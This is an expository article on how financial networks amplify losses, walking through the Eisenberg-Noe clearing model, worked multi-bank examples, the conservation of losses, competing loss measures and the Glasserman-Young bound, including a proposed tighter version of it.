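# How much can a network amplify an initial loss? Theoretical bounds and the conditions that break them

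## How a network of debts passes losses on

Financial contagion is the spread of losses from one institution to others through the ties between them. Banks, insurers and securities dealers lend to one another, partly to even out their needs for cash and partly to share risk, so some of each institution's assets are debts owed by the others. If a borrower defaults, its lenders lose money, and a lender that loses enough will default too. The American insurer AIG came close to setting off such a chain in 2008. It had sold several large banks guarantees against losses on pools of assets, including subprime mortgages, and could not meet its obligations, so the US government provided the money. In *Contagion in Financial Networks*, a survey of the research that followed the crisis, Glasserman and Young (2016) identify AIG as the 2008 case that looks most like one default causing the next.

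Institutions can also fail together without any such ties, so a wave of failures is not by itself evidence that losses spread through a network. By the end of the 1980s, hundreds of American savings and loan institutions had failed, at an estimated cost of $160 billion, although they had few if any claims on one another. Rising interest rates had hurt all of them, and many had made loans in the same regional property market.

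Connecting institutions might increase total losses or only move them around. Ten creditors can absorb a loss that would have bankrupted one, but a loss that falls on a creditor with little to spare causes another failure. Finding out whether connections increase total losses requires calculating who pays whom after a shock, then comparing the losses with those in a similar system without debts between institutions. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed how to calculate these payments, and much of the later work on default cascades builds on their model.

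### Balance sheets and default

The model describes each institution by its balance sheet, which lists what it owns and what it owes. It owns claims on other members of the network and outside assets, which are everything else, such as cash, securities, mortgages and loans to firms. It owes debts to other members and outside debts, such as customers' deposits. Its net worth, which belongs to the shareholders, is what it owns minus what it owes.

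In symbols, institution i has outside assets cᵢ and outside debts bᵢ. Write p̄ᵢⱼ for the amount that i has promised to j, and p̄ᵢ for the total of i's debts, inside and outside the network. Its net worth is then

wᵢ = cᵢ + Σⱼ p̄ⱼᵢ − p̄ᵢ

where the sum covers everything that other members owe to i.

The initial loss comes from outside the network, for example when households stop paying their mortgages. It reduces i's outside assets from cᵢ to cᵢ − xᵢ, where xᵢ is the size of the shock. Shareholders take the first losses, so creditors are still paid in full as long as i's total losses don't exceed its net worth. If they do, i owes more than it has and defaults.

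How losses spread depends on the rules for dividing a defaulting institution's remaining value. *A Dynamic Default Contagion Model* (Feinstein and Sojmark, 2019) lists the four rules that Eisenberg and Noe adopt. Creditors are paid before shareholders. No institution pays more than it owes. All creditors of a defaulting institution, whether banks or depositors, receive the same fraction of their claims. Default itself costs nothing, so all remaining value goes to creditors. The equal-treatment rule is a simplification, since some lenders hold collateral and some claims rank ahead of others. The rule that default costs nothing is harder to defend, because real bankruptcies bring legal fees and long delays, and several later models drop it.

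### Finding the clearing payments

These rules are easy to apply to one institution but harder to apply to a network, because what institution i can pay depends on what others pay it, and their payments may depend in turn on what i pays them. Eisenberg and Noe therefore look for clearing payments, which are mutually consistent payments across the whole network in which each institution either pays its debts in full or pays out all it has.

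Let aᵢⱼ be the share of i's total debts that it owes to j, so aᵢⱼ = p̄ᵢⱼ / p̄ᵢ. Let pᵢ be the total that i actually pays. Clearing payments are those that satisfy, for every i at once,

pᵢ = min( p̄ᵢ , max( 0 , cᵢ − xᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ pⱼ ) )

The sum on the right is i's income from the network, since each member j pays out pⱼ in total and the fraction aⱼᵢ of that goes to i. Adding what is left of i's outside assets gives the total i has available to pay its debts. The "min" means that i pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has. The zero is a safeguard that matters only if a shock can exceed the outside assets it hits.

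A four-bank example from Glasserman and Young's survey shows why one pass through the network may not be enough. Bank C expects 160 from households and 100 from bank B. It owes 100 to bank A, 100 to bank D and 50 to depositors. D owes 300, half of it to A. A owes 360, half of it to B. B owes 200, half of it to C, so the debts form a cycle. Outside the network, A has assets of 120, B has 30 and D has 204. The households then pay C only 40 of the 160 it expects.

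If B pays in full, C has 140 to pay debts of 250, so A and D receive 56 each instead of 100. D then has 260 and defaults. C and D both underpay A, which has 306 and also defaults. This leaves B with 183 to pay debts of 200, so it can pay C only 91.5 instead of the 100 assumed at the start. C therefore has 131.5 to pay out, not 140, and the whole round of payments must be recalculated from the lower figure.

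The second round lowers C's payments to about 130.2, and further rounds converge to exactly 130. At that point A pays 300 of its 360, B pays 180 of its 200 and D pays 256 of its 300. Each correction is only 15 percent of the one before, because depositors and other outside creditors bear part of the shortfall at every step round the circle, leaving 15 percent of any change in C's payments to reach C again.

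The general procedure works the same way. We first suppose that everyone pays in full, then put those payments into the right-hand side of the equation, take the results as the new payments, and repeat. An institution that receives less never pays more, so payments never rise from one round to the next. They also cannot fall below zero, so they converge, and the limit satisfies the equation.

Repeated substitution can take many rounds to settle. Eisenberg and Noe's algorithm, which Feinstein and Sojmark describe briefly, is quicker. It keeps a list of defaulters, solves for payments assuming only those institutions default, adds any others that now fall short, and repeats until the list stops growing. With n institutions, the list can grow at most n times. In the four-bank example, the list starts with C, then adds A and D, then B, after which four linear equations give the exact answer.

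*How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* (Glasserman and Young, 2013) rules out more than one answer by requiring that, from any institution, some chain of debts leads to a creditor outside the network. The matrix A of all the shares aᵢⱼ then has a spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, below 1. This makes repeated rounds of transmission die out, as the corrections did in the four-bank circle.

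To prove uniqueness, suppose p′ and p″ both satisfy the clearing equation. Eisenberg and Noe had shown that every institution's final net worth must be the same under both. Equating the two expressions for net worth and cancelling the outside assets gives (p″ − p′)A = p″ − p′. If the two sets of payments differed, 1 would be an eigenvalue of A, which is impossible because A's spectral radius is below 1.

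The condition excludes closed circles of debt. If two firms owe each other 10, own nothing else and have no other creditors, it is consistent for both to pay 10, but also for both to pay 3 or nothing. Eisenberg and Noe's original condition was different. It required every institution's chain of debts to reach some member with cash. Stachurski (2022), in a note that shares their paper's title, *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, proved that even this is unnecessary if one assumes that a group with no cash pays nothing. That assumption seems sensible for the two firms, since neither has any money to make the first payment.

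### A centre and four outer banks

Glasserman and Young's 2013 paper, published in a journal in 2015, contains a simpler network. A bank at the centre has outside assets of 150. It owes 100 to outside creditors and 10 to each of four outer banks, so its debts total 140 and its net worth is 10. Each outer bank has outside assets of 50 and its claim of 10 on the bank at the centre. It owes 55 to outside creditors, which leaves a net worth of 5.

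Suppose a shock of 10 hits only the centre's outside assets, reducing them to 140. The centre's net worth falls to zero, but it can still pay everyone in full, so the outer banks lose nothing.

With a shock of 80, the centre has 70 left, half of what it owes, so it pays half of each debt. The outside creditors get 50 instead of 100, and each outer bank gets 5 instead of 10. Each outer bank then has 50 + 5 = 55, exactly what it owes, so all four have lost their entire net worth but none has defaulted. Any larger shock to the centre makes all four default at once. At 94, for instance, the centre has 56 left and pays 40 percent of each debt, so each outer bank has 54 to meet debts of 55.

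| Shock to the centre | 0 | 10 | 80 | 94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre's remaining assets | 150 | 140 | 70 | 56 |
| Centre pays its outside creditors | 100 | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Centre pays each outer bank | 10 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Each outer bank's total assets | 60 | 60 | 55 | 54 |
| Each outer bank pays (owes 55) | 55 | 55 | 55 | 54 |
| Banks in default | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The centre fails once its loss passes 10, but the loss must reach 80 to exhaust the outer banks, because most of the shortfall (the part of its debts that the centre does not pay) falls on creditors outside the network. Of every 7 units of shortfall, outside creditors bear 5 and the four outer banks split the other 2.

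That fraction, two sevenths, is the centre's financial connectivity: the share of an institution's liabilities that it owes to other members of the network. Its symbol is β, and in the notation above

βᵢ = (p̄ᵢ − bᵢ) / p̄ᵢ

which for the centre is 40/140 = 2/7. (The formula printed in the 2013 paper is ambiguous. Taken with that paper's earlier definition of total debts it would give 140/240, but the worked example there uses 2/7, and the 2016 survey has the version above.) The outer banks owe nothing inside the network, so their β is zero.

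Connectivity can rise without any change in net worth. Glasserman and Young also consider a ring of outer banks in which each owes an amount y to the next. Each outer bank gains a claim of y and a debt of y, so its net worth stays at 5, and a shock of 80 to the centre still leaves it exactly solvent. But its β is now y/(55 + y), which reaches one half when y is 55. Banks can expand their balance sheets by borrowing from one another in this way while their mortgages and business loans stay the same.

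Connectivity measures how much of a shortfall stays inside the network. How easily an institution comes to have a shortfall depends on its outside leverage, λ, which is its outside assets divided by its net worth:

λᵢ = cᵢ / wᵢ

The centre's outside leverage, λ, is 150/10 = 15, so losing one fifteenth of its outside assets, about 6.7 percent, wipes out its net worth. An outer bank's λ is 50/5 = 10, so a 10 percent loss wipes out its net worth. Ordinary leverage also counts claims on other banks, which would make an outer bank's ratio 60/5 = 12. Outside leverage fits a model in which the initial shocks hit only outside assets.

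An analyst can calculate both β and λ from an institution's own accounts, without knowing which members it borrows from. This matters because even regulators with confidential data lack detailed knowledge of many parts of the financial network.

### The same banks without the links

To measure what the links contribute, Glasserman and Young compare the network with a copy in which the members owe each other nothing. They keep every net worth the same by adding a fictitious outside item to each balance sheet, equal to the net value of the links they removed. The centre acquires a debt of 40 to outsiders, and each outer bank acquires an outside asset of 10. Without these items, the centre would shed 40 of debt and its net worth would rise from 10 to 50, while each outer bank would lose a claim of 10 and start out insolvent, with a net worth of −5.

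Both systems face the same shocks to the original outside assets, and the fictitious assets are risk-free. A direct loss of more than 10 still makes the centre default, and a direct loss of more than 5 still makes an outer bank default, but the centre's failure no longer causes losses at the other banks. When a shock of 94 hits the centre alone, five banks default in the connected system and one in the copy.

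This design also deals with failures of the savings and loan kind. If all the banks have lent into the same property market, their shocks will tend to arrive together in both systems, so the comparison does not count this as an effect of the network. Glasserman and Young replace the loans between banks with safe assets, which if anything makes the links look worse than they are. An outer bank that had never lent to the centre might well have put its 10 into more mortgages, which can also go bad.

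Their amplification ratio is the expected losses in the connected network divided by the expected losses in the copy without links. Expected losses are averaged over all possible shocks, weighted by probability. A ratio of 1 would mean that the links add no losses on average, and their theorem sets an upper limit on the ratio.

The ratio takes the debts as given and leaves out the benefits that led banks to lend to one another. In a model by Allen and Gale from 2000, which the 2016 survey describes, banks in a region where many depositors want their money back can draw on banks in a region where few do, and so avoid selling long-term investments early at a loss. The banks in Glasserman and Young's copy have no such lending, but the lack of it does them no harm. An amplification ratio above 1 therefore does not show that the banks would be better off unconnected.

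## What counts as a loss, and why clearing debts destroys no value

The amplification ratio depends on what one counts as a loss. Suppose a shock of 100 hits the centre of the five-bank network. The centre has 50 left to pay debts of 140, so it pays 35.7 percent of each. Each outer bank receives 3.57 instead of 10, which leaves it with 53.57 to meet debts of 55. All five banks default, but the losses of the people who bear them in the end add up to exactly 100:

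| Who bears the loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Centre's shareholders | 10 |
| Outer banks' shareholders | 20 |
| Centre's outside creditors | 64.29 |
| Outer banks' outside creditors | 5.71 |
| Total | 100 |

This total is the final loss, which is what shareholders and outside creditors lose in the end, with each unit counted once. The links changed only who bore this loss, since the total is also 100 in the copy without links, where the centre's shareholders lose 10 and its creditors lose 90.

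### The conservation argument

The same holds for any network that follows Eisenberg and Noe's rules. Visentin, Battiston and D'Errico (2016), in *Rethinking Financial Contagion*, call this the conservation of losses. They say researchers have often overlooked it, although Eisenberg and Noe noted in their original paper that the system neither creates nor destroys value.

The proof compares each balance sheet before and after the shock. Before it, institution i's assets equal its debts plus its net worth:

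cᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ p̄ⱼ = p̄ᵢ + wᵢ

Afterwards, everything i still has goes to its creditors or stays with its shareholders. Write eᵢ for what the shareholders keep, which is zero if i defaults:

cᵢ − xᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ pⱼ = pᵢ + eᵢ

Let sᵢ = p̄ᵢ − pᵢ be i's shortfall. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

xᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ sⱼ = sᵢ + (wᵢ − eᵢ)

The left side is what i loses, on its outside assets and on its claims inside the network. The right side divides that loss between i's creditors and its shareholders. Now add up these equations for all institutions. On the left, the part of j's shortfall that falls on other members comes to βⱼsⱼ, because βⱼ is the share of j's debts that it owes inside the network. Moving those terms to the right leaves

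Σ xᵢ = Σ (wᵢ − eᵢ) + Σ (1 − βᵢ) sᵢ

The first sum on the right is the shareholders' loss, and the second is the outside creditors' loss. Together they equal the initial shock, whatever the pattern of debts.

The proof assumes only that outside assets lose nothing beyond the initial shock and that no value disappears between a defaulting institution and its creditors. It doesn't use the equal-treatment rule. Under another order of priority, the outside creditors' share of each shortfall would no longer be 1 − βᵢ, but the total would still equal the shock.

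Visentin and colleagues rearrange the result into a formula for H, the fraction of the network's total net worth that clearing wipes out:

H = [ Σ xᵢ − Σ (1 − βᵢ) sᵢ ] / Σ wᵢ

In the five-bank example this is (100 − 70)/30 = 1, so all the equity is gone.

They also describe the network as equivalent to one large bank with a merged balance sheet. This is right for the final loss. It is also right for lost equity if the members have no outside creditors, but not in general. If the centre loses 20, a merger of the five banks could absorb the whole loss with its combined net worth of 30. In the actual network, the centre's shareholders lose 10 and the centre falls 10 short on its debts. Its outside creditors bear 7.14 of that shortfall because the outer banks' shareholders have no duty to rescue them. The outer banks lose the other 2.86, so shareholders lose 12.86 in all.

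### A limit on the second round

The formula for H requires the clearing payments, which an analyst may not be able to calculate without knowing the whole network. Visentin and colleagues therefore derive an upper limit that requires only the accounts of the institutions the shock hits directly.

They split the loss of equity into two rounds. In the first, each institution loses net worth to its own shock, up to all it has. The second round consists of the further equity that institutions lose because others fail to pay them. If D₁ is the set of institutions whose own shock exceeds their net worth, then

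second-round loss of equity ≤ Σ βᵢ (xᵢ − wᵢ), summed over i in D₁

To see why, we can subtract the first-round losses from the total shock, which leaves the sum of xᵢ − wᵢ over D₁, the part of the shocks that net worth could not absorb. Each institution in D₁ falls short by at least its own excess, xᵢ − wᵢ, and its outside creditors bear a fraction 1 − βᵢ of the shortfall, so at most a fraction βᵢ of the excess can fall on the shareholders of other members.

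With a shock of 80 to the centre, the limit is 2/7 of 70, or 20, and the outer banks lose exactly 20. With a shock of 100, the limit rises to 25.71, but the outer banks have only 20 of equity to lose, so their outside creditors bear the other 5.71. The limit is exact with a single wave of defaults and loose with more, because outside creditors absorb part of the loss at each new default.

Visentin and colleagues illustrate the single-wave case with three arrangements of four banks. In each, one bank with a net worth of 5 loses 8, so its losses exceed its net worth by 3. It owes a fifth of its debts to other banks, so it passes on a fifth of that excess, or 0.6, to them. In one arrangement three banks share this loss, and in the other two a single bank bears all of it. The second-round loss is 1.71 percent of total equity in all three arrangements.

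### Rival measures

Researchers disagree on how to measure losses. Eisenberg and Noe suggested counting the waves of default that a shock sets off. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks Revisited*, a paper from August 2026, treats a network as efficient if it keeps the number of liquidated banks as low as possible. Cont, Moussa and Santos add up lost bank equity, which indicates how much the banks can still lend, and H is a measure of the same kind. Others count only the losses of households and firms outside the financial system.

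Glasserman and Young's theorem uses the write-down total, which is the part of the shocks absorbed by the net worth of the institutions hit, plus every shortfall in the network. For a shock of 100 to the centre, the centre's equity absorbs 10, the centre's shortfall is 90 and the outer banks' shortfalls are 5.71, for a total of 105.71. This exceeds the final loss because it includes the 5.71 twice, once when the centre fails to pay the outer banks and again when they fail to pay their own creditors.

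In their 2016 survey, Glasserman and Young use a larger figure, which adds all the shortfalls to the whole shock. The same event then costs 195.71. The measures give very different answers about the effect of the links:

| Measure, for a shock of 100 to the centre | Connected network | Copy without links | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Write-down total | 105.71 | 100 | 1.06 |
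| Whole shock plus all shortfalls | 195.71 | 190 | 1.03 |
| Bank equity lost | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Outside creditors' losses | 70 | 90 | 0.78 |
| Banks in default | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The apparent gain for outside creditors comes from the copy's fictitious debt of 40, which outsiders hold. The original outside creditors lose 64.29 in the copy and 70 in the network. The tripling of lost equity is real within the model, because the outer banks' shareholders lose 20 that they would have kept without the links.

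*Assessing Contagion Risk in a Financial Network* (2019), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, applies the measure that includes the whole shock to the same five banks. A shock of 94 gives 182 in the connected network and 178 in the copy, an increase of 2.3 percent. The post then adds the ring of debts between the outer banks, each set at 10, and the total rises to 182.73. Yet the ring causes no extra loss to any shareholder or outside creditor. The outer banks' depositors lose 1 at each bank with or without it. The extra 0.73 consists entirely of shortfalls in the outer banks' payments to one another.

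### The case for counting a loss more than once

Repeated counting matters more in a chain of debts. In an example from Glasserman and Young's survey, a mortgage company has outside assets of 100 and owes 95 to bank B. B owes 60 to depositors and 30 to bank C. Outside firms owe C another 20, and C owes 49 to its own depositors. The mortgage company, B and C therefore have net worths of 5, 5 and 1.

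If the mortgage company loses 25, it can pay B only 75. B then pays five sixths of its debts, so its depositors lose 10 and C loses 5. C has 45 to pay its depositors, who lose 4. The final loss is 25, of which shareholders bear 11 and depositors 14. Write-downs total 44, and the measure that includes the whole shock is 64. Glasserman and Young report 64 and say the network has amplified the shock by partly destroying the value of a series of debts.

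They defend this by arguing that debts between banks are like intermediate goods, which firms buy to make other goods. The contracts are worth something to both banks, so damage to them is a real economic loss.

The analogy is awkward because national accountants leave intermediate goods out of a country's output to avoid counting the same value twice. The price of bread already includes the flour. Similarly, the 4 that C's depositors lose is part of the 5 that C lost on its loan to B. Any further harm from the broken contracts comes on top of the unpaid amounts, and the clearing model doesn't estimate it. The survey lists several such harms, including reduced lending and the early liquidation of investments, but adds that economists still know little about how financial losses translate into lost welfare. The write-down total is at best a rough proxy for these harms.

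A better reason to use this measure in a theorem that sets an upper limit is that it is generous in attributing losses to the network, as Glasserman and Young concede in their 2013 paper. If the amplification is small even on a generous count, it is small on a stricter one too. Leaving out the write-downs of debts between members, as they suggest for a stricter measure, would bring the ratio down to 1 or less. The argument doesn't extend to every measure, though. In the five-bank example, the links raise total write-downs by 6 percent but triple the loss of bank equity.

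### Which measure the theorem limits

The December 2013 version of Glasserman and Young's paper defines total loss inconsistently. Equation 42 includes the whole shock plus all shortfalls, while equation 49 includes only the part of each shock that net worth absorbs. Equation 49 also expresses the shortfalls through node depth, the average number of times a unit of shortfall is written down before it leaves the group of defaulting institutions.

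The proof of the theorem starts from equation 49 and sets the expected loss in the copy without links equal to the expected shock, which fits the second definition but not the first. The theorem published in 2015 also limits the write-down total. Glasserman and Young confirm this in a footnote to their survey and add that the same limit holds for the larger measure.

The ratio can only fall, because moving from the write-down total to the larger measure adds the same amount to both systems, the part of the direct shocks that exceeds net worth. In the example, the gap between the network and the copy stays at 5.71 while the loss in the copy grows from 100 to 190.

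### Two readings of conservation

Visentin and colleagues regard conservation as a serious defect in a model used for stress tests. If the final loss always equals the initial shock, the model rules out amplification by construction, so a researcher who finds none has learned nothing about banks. They find it worrying that most practitioners relied on this model when they concluded that contagion through interbank lending was unlikely.

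To support this, they took the accounts of the 50 largest listed banks in the EU from the end of 2005 to September 2015. They lacked data on who owed what to whom, so they generated 1,000 possible networks for each quarter. They reduced every bank's outside assets by 1 percent. Under Eisenberg and Noe's rules, the final loss of equity was almost identical to the direct loss, even in the quarters of the 2008 crisis.

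Conservation is not enough to explain that result, because it fixes only the sum of shareholders' and outside creditors' losses. H covers only the shareholders' part, which clearing can increase a great deal, as in the five-bank example. A simpler explanation is that a 1 percent shock bankrupts hardly any banks. In the paper's own simulation for the second quarter of 2010, virtually no bank defaulted at shocks below 1.5 percent. At that size, a version of the model with bankruptcy costs also showed no significant second round, even though it does not conserve losses. Models that let losses spread before any bank defaults did show one.

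Defenders of the model consider conservation useful because it isolates the effect of direct debts. Glasserman and Young conclude that simple domino effects are limited, and that large losses from contagion need some further mechanism. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks*, a 2020 survey, likewise notes that without bankruptcy costs, defaults determine who ends up with the value but not how much there is. In *Network models of financial systemic risk*, Caccioli, Barucca and Kobayashi (2017) give a practical reason for separating shocks that come from the wider economy from the extra losses that the financial system adds. Regulators can do little about the shocks, but they may be able to prevent the extra losses.

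The two sides agree on the mathematics, and the defenders' reading seems better as long as nobody presents the model as a forecast of losses in a crisis. The theorem is informative because total write-downs can exceed the shock, as they do in the chain of three. But it cannot show that real defaults destroy little value, because the model assumes that defaults destroy none. To make real crises more like the model, Visentin and colleagues propose that regulators collect data on individual positions and set up legally binding arrangements for clearing debts quickly, so that creditors spend less time guessing what they will recover.

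## The Glasserman–Young bound on expected losses

Glasserman and Young's theorem limits the amplification ratio for the write-down total. To calculate the limit, an analyst needs each institution's outside assets, c, its probability of direct default, δ, and the largest financial connectivity in the network, β+. Direct default means that an institution's own shock uses up its net worth, so if Xᵢ is the random shock to institution i, δᵢ is the probability that Xᵢ ≥ wᵢ. The theorem is

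amplification ratio ≤ 1 + Σ δᵢcᵢ / [ (1 − β+) Σ cᵢ ]

The ratio of Σ δᵢcᵢ to Σ cᵢ is the average probability of direct default, weighted by each institution's outside assets. *Empirical Network Contagion for U.S. Financial Institutions* (Duarte and Jones, 2017) calls the other factor, 1/(1 − β+), the connectivity multiplier.

Glasserman and Young estimated β+ at 0.43 for large European banks, a figure that comes from two of them, Dexia and DZ Bank. If no bank has more than a 1 percent chance of direct default, the second term is at most 0.01/0.57, or 0.0175, so the debts between the banks raise expected losses by at most 1.75 percent.

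The bound holds for any pattern of debts that fits the balance sheets. *Systemic risk in interbank networks* (2021) describes it as a maximum and not an expected value. This is partly right, because the theorem allows for the worst possible network, but the losses it bounds are averaged over shocks.

### Node depth

The proof starts from the shortfall of a single defaulting institution. Its shortfall is its own shock, plus what it loses on claims on other defaulters, minus its net worth. If D is the set of institutions that default, then for every i in D

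sᵢ = xᵢ − wᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ sⱼ

where the sum runs over the other members of D. Treat the shortfalls, shocks and net worths as row vectors, and let A_D be the part of the matrix A that covers debts among the defaulters. The equation becomes s = (x − w) + sA_D. Putting the right-hand side back in for s, again and again, gives

s = (x − w)(I + A_D + A_D² + A_D³ + …)

where I is the identity matrix. The series converges because A has a spectral radius below 1. The first term is the loss when it first exceeds an institution's net worth, the second is the part that passes to other defaulters, the third is the part that passes on again, and so on. Adding up all the shortfalls gives

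Σ sᵢ = Σ (xᵢ − wᵢ) uᵢ, summed over i in D

The coefficient uᵢ is the node depth of i, the sum of row i of the series. It also satisfies uᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ aᵢⱼuⱼ, where the sum is again over j in D.

Glasserman and Young interpret node depth as a waiting time, the average number of steps one unit of i's shortfall takes to leave D. The unit first passes to one of i's creditors, chosen at random in proportion to what i owes each of them. If that creditor has also defaulted, the unit adds to the creditor's own shortfall and moves on to one of its creditors. It leaves D when it reaches an outside creditor or a solvent member of the network.

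In the chain from the previous section, the mortgage company owes everything to bank B, B owes a third of its debts to bank C, and C owes only its depositors. If all three default, C's depth is 1, B's is 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, and the mortgage company's is 1 + 4/3 = 7/3. (Glasserman and Young's survey gives 1.5 for B and 2.5 for the mortgage company, as if B owed half its debts to C, but in their example it owes C 30 out of 90.)

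A shock of 25 exceeds the mortgage company's net worth by 20, so the shortfalls total 20 × 7/3 − 5 × 4/3 − 1 × 1 = 39. The two subtracted terms are the net worths of B and C, multiplied by their depths because a loss that B absorbs cannot go on to C. Adding the 5 that the company's own net worth absorbs gives total write-downs of 44, as before.

An upper limit on depth requires no knowledge of the network. Every institution owes at least a fraction 1 − β+ of its debts to outsiders, so at most β+ of a shortfall remains in the network after one step, at most β+² after two, and so on. Hence

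uᵢ ≤ 1 + β+ + β+² + … = 1/(1 − β+)

With β+ at 0.43, a unit of shortfall leads to at most 1.75 units of write-downs on average, whichever banks default.

### A ring of debts

Depth can grow much larger when defaulters owe one another money in a circle. Suppose again that each outer bank in the five-bank network owes y to the next, with y = 495. Each outer bank then owes 550 in total, 495 to its neighbour and 55 to outside creditors, so its connectivity is 0.9.

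Without the ring, a shock of 100 to the centre leaves each outer bank 1.43 short, and the bank's outside creditors bear the whole shortfall. With the ring, outside creditors bear only a tenth of each shortfall and the next bank bears the rest. Since all four outer banks are in the same position, each receives as much loss from one neighbour as it passes to the other. Each bank's shortfall is therefore 1.43 + 1.29 + 1.16 + … = 14.29.

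The outer banks' depth is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The centre owes them 2/7 of its debts, so its depth is 1 + (2/7) × 10 = 27/7, or about 3.86. Total write-downs rise from 105.71 without the ring to 157.14, of which 10 comes from the centre's net worth, 90 from its shortfall and 57.14 from the outer banks' shortfalls.

| Debt to the next outer bank, y | 0 | 22 | 55 | 495 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity of outer banks | 0 | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
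| Depth of outer banks | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 10 |
| Depth of the centre | 1.29 | 1.4 | 1.57 | 3.86 |
| Write-down total, shock of 100 | 105.71 | 108 | 111.43 | 157.14 |
| Final loss | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The final loss stays at 100, as conservation requires. Each outer bank's outside creditors lose a tenth of 14.29, or 1.43, the same as without the ring. Glasserman and Young distinguish contagion, which makes more institutions default, from amplification, which deepens the losses among those that have already defaulted. The ring causes no extra defaults, so it produces only amplification.

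The four banks could avoid these extra write-downs by cancelling the ring before the shock, since each owes 495 and is owed 495. Netting between pairs of banks would not work, because no two banks in the ring owe each other money. Banks might build up such debts without noticing that they form a ring. Glasserman and Young connect the danger to the inflated balance sheets that Janet Yellen described in 2013.

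The ring also shows how depth differs from common measures of importance in a network, such as eigenvector centrality, which ranks an institution highly if other highly ranked institutions owe it money. The central bank in the ring ranks below the outer banks on this measure, whatever the size of the ring, because no other bank owes it anything. Depth depends instead on where an institution's own debts lead. The centre is deeper than the outer banks when y is less than 22 and shallower when y is more than 22.

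### From depth to the theorem

For a given shock, the write-down total is

L(x) = Σ min(xᵢ, wᵢ) + Σ (xᵢ − wᵢ) uᵢ

where the first sum covers all institutions and the second covers those in D. Some members of D default only because others failed to pay them. Their own shocks are smaller than their net worths, so their terms in the second sum are negative. Dropping those terms can only raise the total, and so can replacing every depth with its upper limit:

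L(x) ≤ Σ min(xᵢ, wᵢ) + [1/(1 − β+)] Σ max(xᵢ − wᵢ, 0)

The next step is to average over shocks, which requires an upper bound on the expected excess, the average of max(Xᵢ − wᵢ, 0). Glasserman and Young borrow a result from reliability engineering, the study of how long machines last. A machine has an increasing failure rate if its chance of breaking down in the next moment, given that it still works, rises with age. Similarly, a loss has an increasing failure rate if it becomes more likely to stop growing as it gets larger. Normal and uniform distributions have this property, and so does the exponential if a constant rate counts as increasing.

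An increasing failure rate implies that a new machine is better than a used one. *Estimating Distributions with Failure Rate Properties from Noisy Quantile Data* (2026) explains this as a comparison of survival probabilities: a machine that has already run for some time is no more likely to last another year than a new machine is to last its first. The theorem uses only the version for averages, in which a used machine's expected remaining life is no longer than a new machine's expected life. Applied to losses, it means that once a shock has used up a bank's net worth, the further loss is on average no larger than the bank's average loss from the start:

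E[Xᵢ − wᵢ | Xᵢ ≥ wᵢ] ≤ E[Xᵢ]

Multiplying by the probability of direct default gives E[max(Xᵢ − wᵢ, 0)] ≤ δᵢE[Xᵢ]. If a bank has an expected loss of 2 and a 1 percent chance of direct default, its expected loss beyond its net worth is at most 0.02.

Glasserman and Young then replace min(Xᵢ, wᵢ) with Xᵢ, which is never smaller, and obtain

expected write-downs ≤ Σ E[Xᵢ] + [1/(1 − β+)] Σ δᵢE[Xᵢ]

In the copy without links, expected write-downs are Σ E[Xᵢ]. If expected shocks are proportional to outside assets, dividing the bound on the linked network's expected losses by this sum gives the theorem.

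### How loose the limit is

The replacement of min(Xᵢ, wᵢ) with Xᵢ counts the loss beyond net worth one time too many. That loss is part of Xᵢ, but the second sum already includes it. Keeping the first term exact, we can write E[min(Xᵢ, wᵢ)] as E[Xᵢ] minus the expected excess. The coefficient on the excess falls from 1/(1 − β+) to 1/(1 − β+) − 1, which equals β+/(1 − β+), and so

amplification ratio ≤ 1 + β+ Σ δᵢcᵢ / [ (1 − β+) Σ cᵢ ]

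This is only arithmetic on Glasserman and Young's own steps, but it more than halves their European figure, from 1.75 percent to 0.75 percent. It also gives the right answer when no institution owes anything to another. The ratio must then be exactly 1, while the published formula allows an extra loss equal to the average default probability. The correction matters less as connectivity rises:

| Largest connectivity, β+ | Limit on depth | Published limit on extra expected loss, δ = 1% | Limit with the first term exact |
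|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 0% |
| 0.43 | 1.75 | 1.75% | 0.75% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100% | 99% |

The ring shows how much the other steps can loosen the bound. For a shock of 100 to the centre, the exact calculation is 10 + 90 × 27/7 − 20 × 10 = 157.14, where the 20 is the outer banks' combined net worth. Dropping that net worth raises the total to 357.14. Then replacing the centre's depth of 27/7 with the limit of 10 raises it to 910.

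The second of these increases is easy to avoid. After one step, at most a fraction βᵢ of i's own shortfall is still inside the network, so i's depth is at most 1 + βᵢ/(1 − β+). For the centre this gives exactly 27/7. Using this bound in the proof replaces β+ Σ δᵢcᵢ in the tighter formula with Σ βᵢδᵢcᵢ, so each bank's own connectivity is used instead of the highest one. If the average connectivity, weighted by outside assets, were 0.15 and every δ were 1 percent, the limit on the extra loss would fall from 0.75 percent to 0.26 percent. An analyst who can calculate β+ already has the data for this.

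The step based on failure rates loosens the bound much less, at least for one family of distributions that Glasserman and Young use in their survey. In this family, the chance that a bank loses more than a fraction y of its outside assets is (1 − y)^q, for some q of at least 1. The expected excess is then exactly 1 − 1/λ times the limit, where λ is outside leverage. For the bank at the centre, whose λ is 15, the limit overstates the expected excess by about 7 percent.

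### Testing the assumptions

The theorem assumes that banks' expected losses are proportional to their outside assets. This is a strong assumption, because one bank may hold government bonds while another lends to property developers. But it matters less than this suggests, because the proof uses it only in the last line. Without it, the average default probability is weighted by expected losses instead of outside assets.

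Suppose two banks each have outside assets of 100. One has an expected loss of 4 and a 10 percent chance of direct default, and the other has an expected loss of 1 and a 0.1 percent chance. Their average default probability is 5.05 percent when weighted by assets and 8.02 percent when weighted by expected losses, so the published formula would be too low by more than a third. But neither average can exceed the highest default probability δ in the network, so the 1.75 percent bound for European banks holds even without proportional shocks, provided that no bank's δ exceeds 1 percent.

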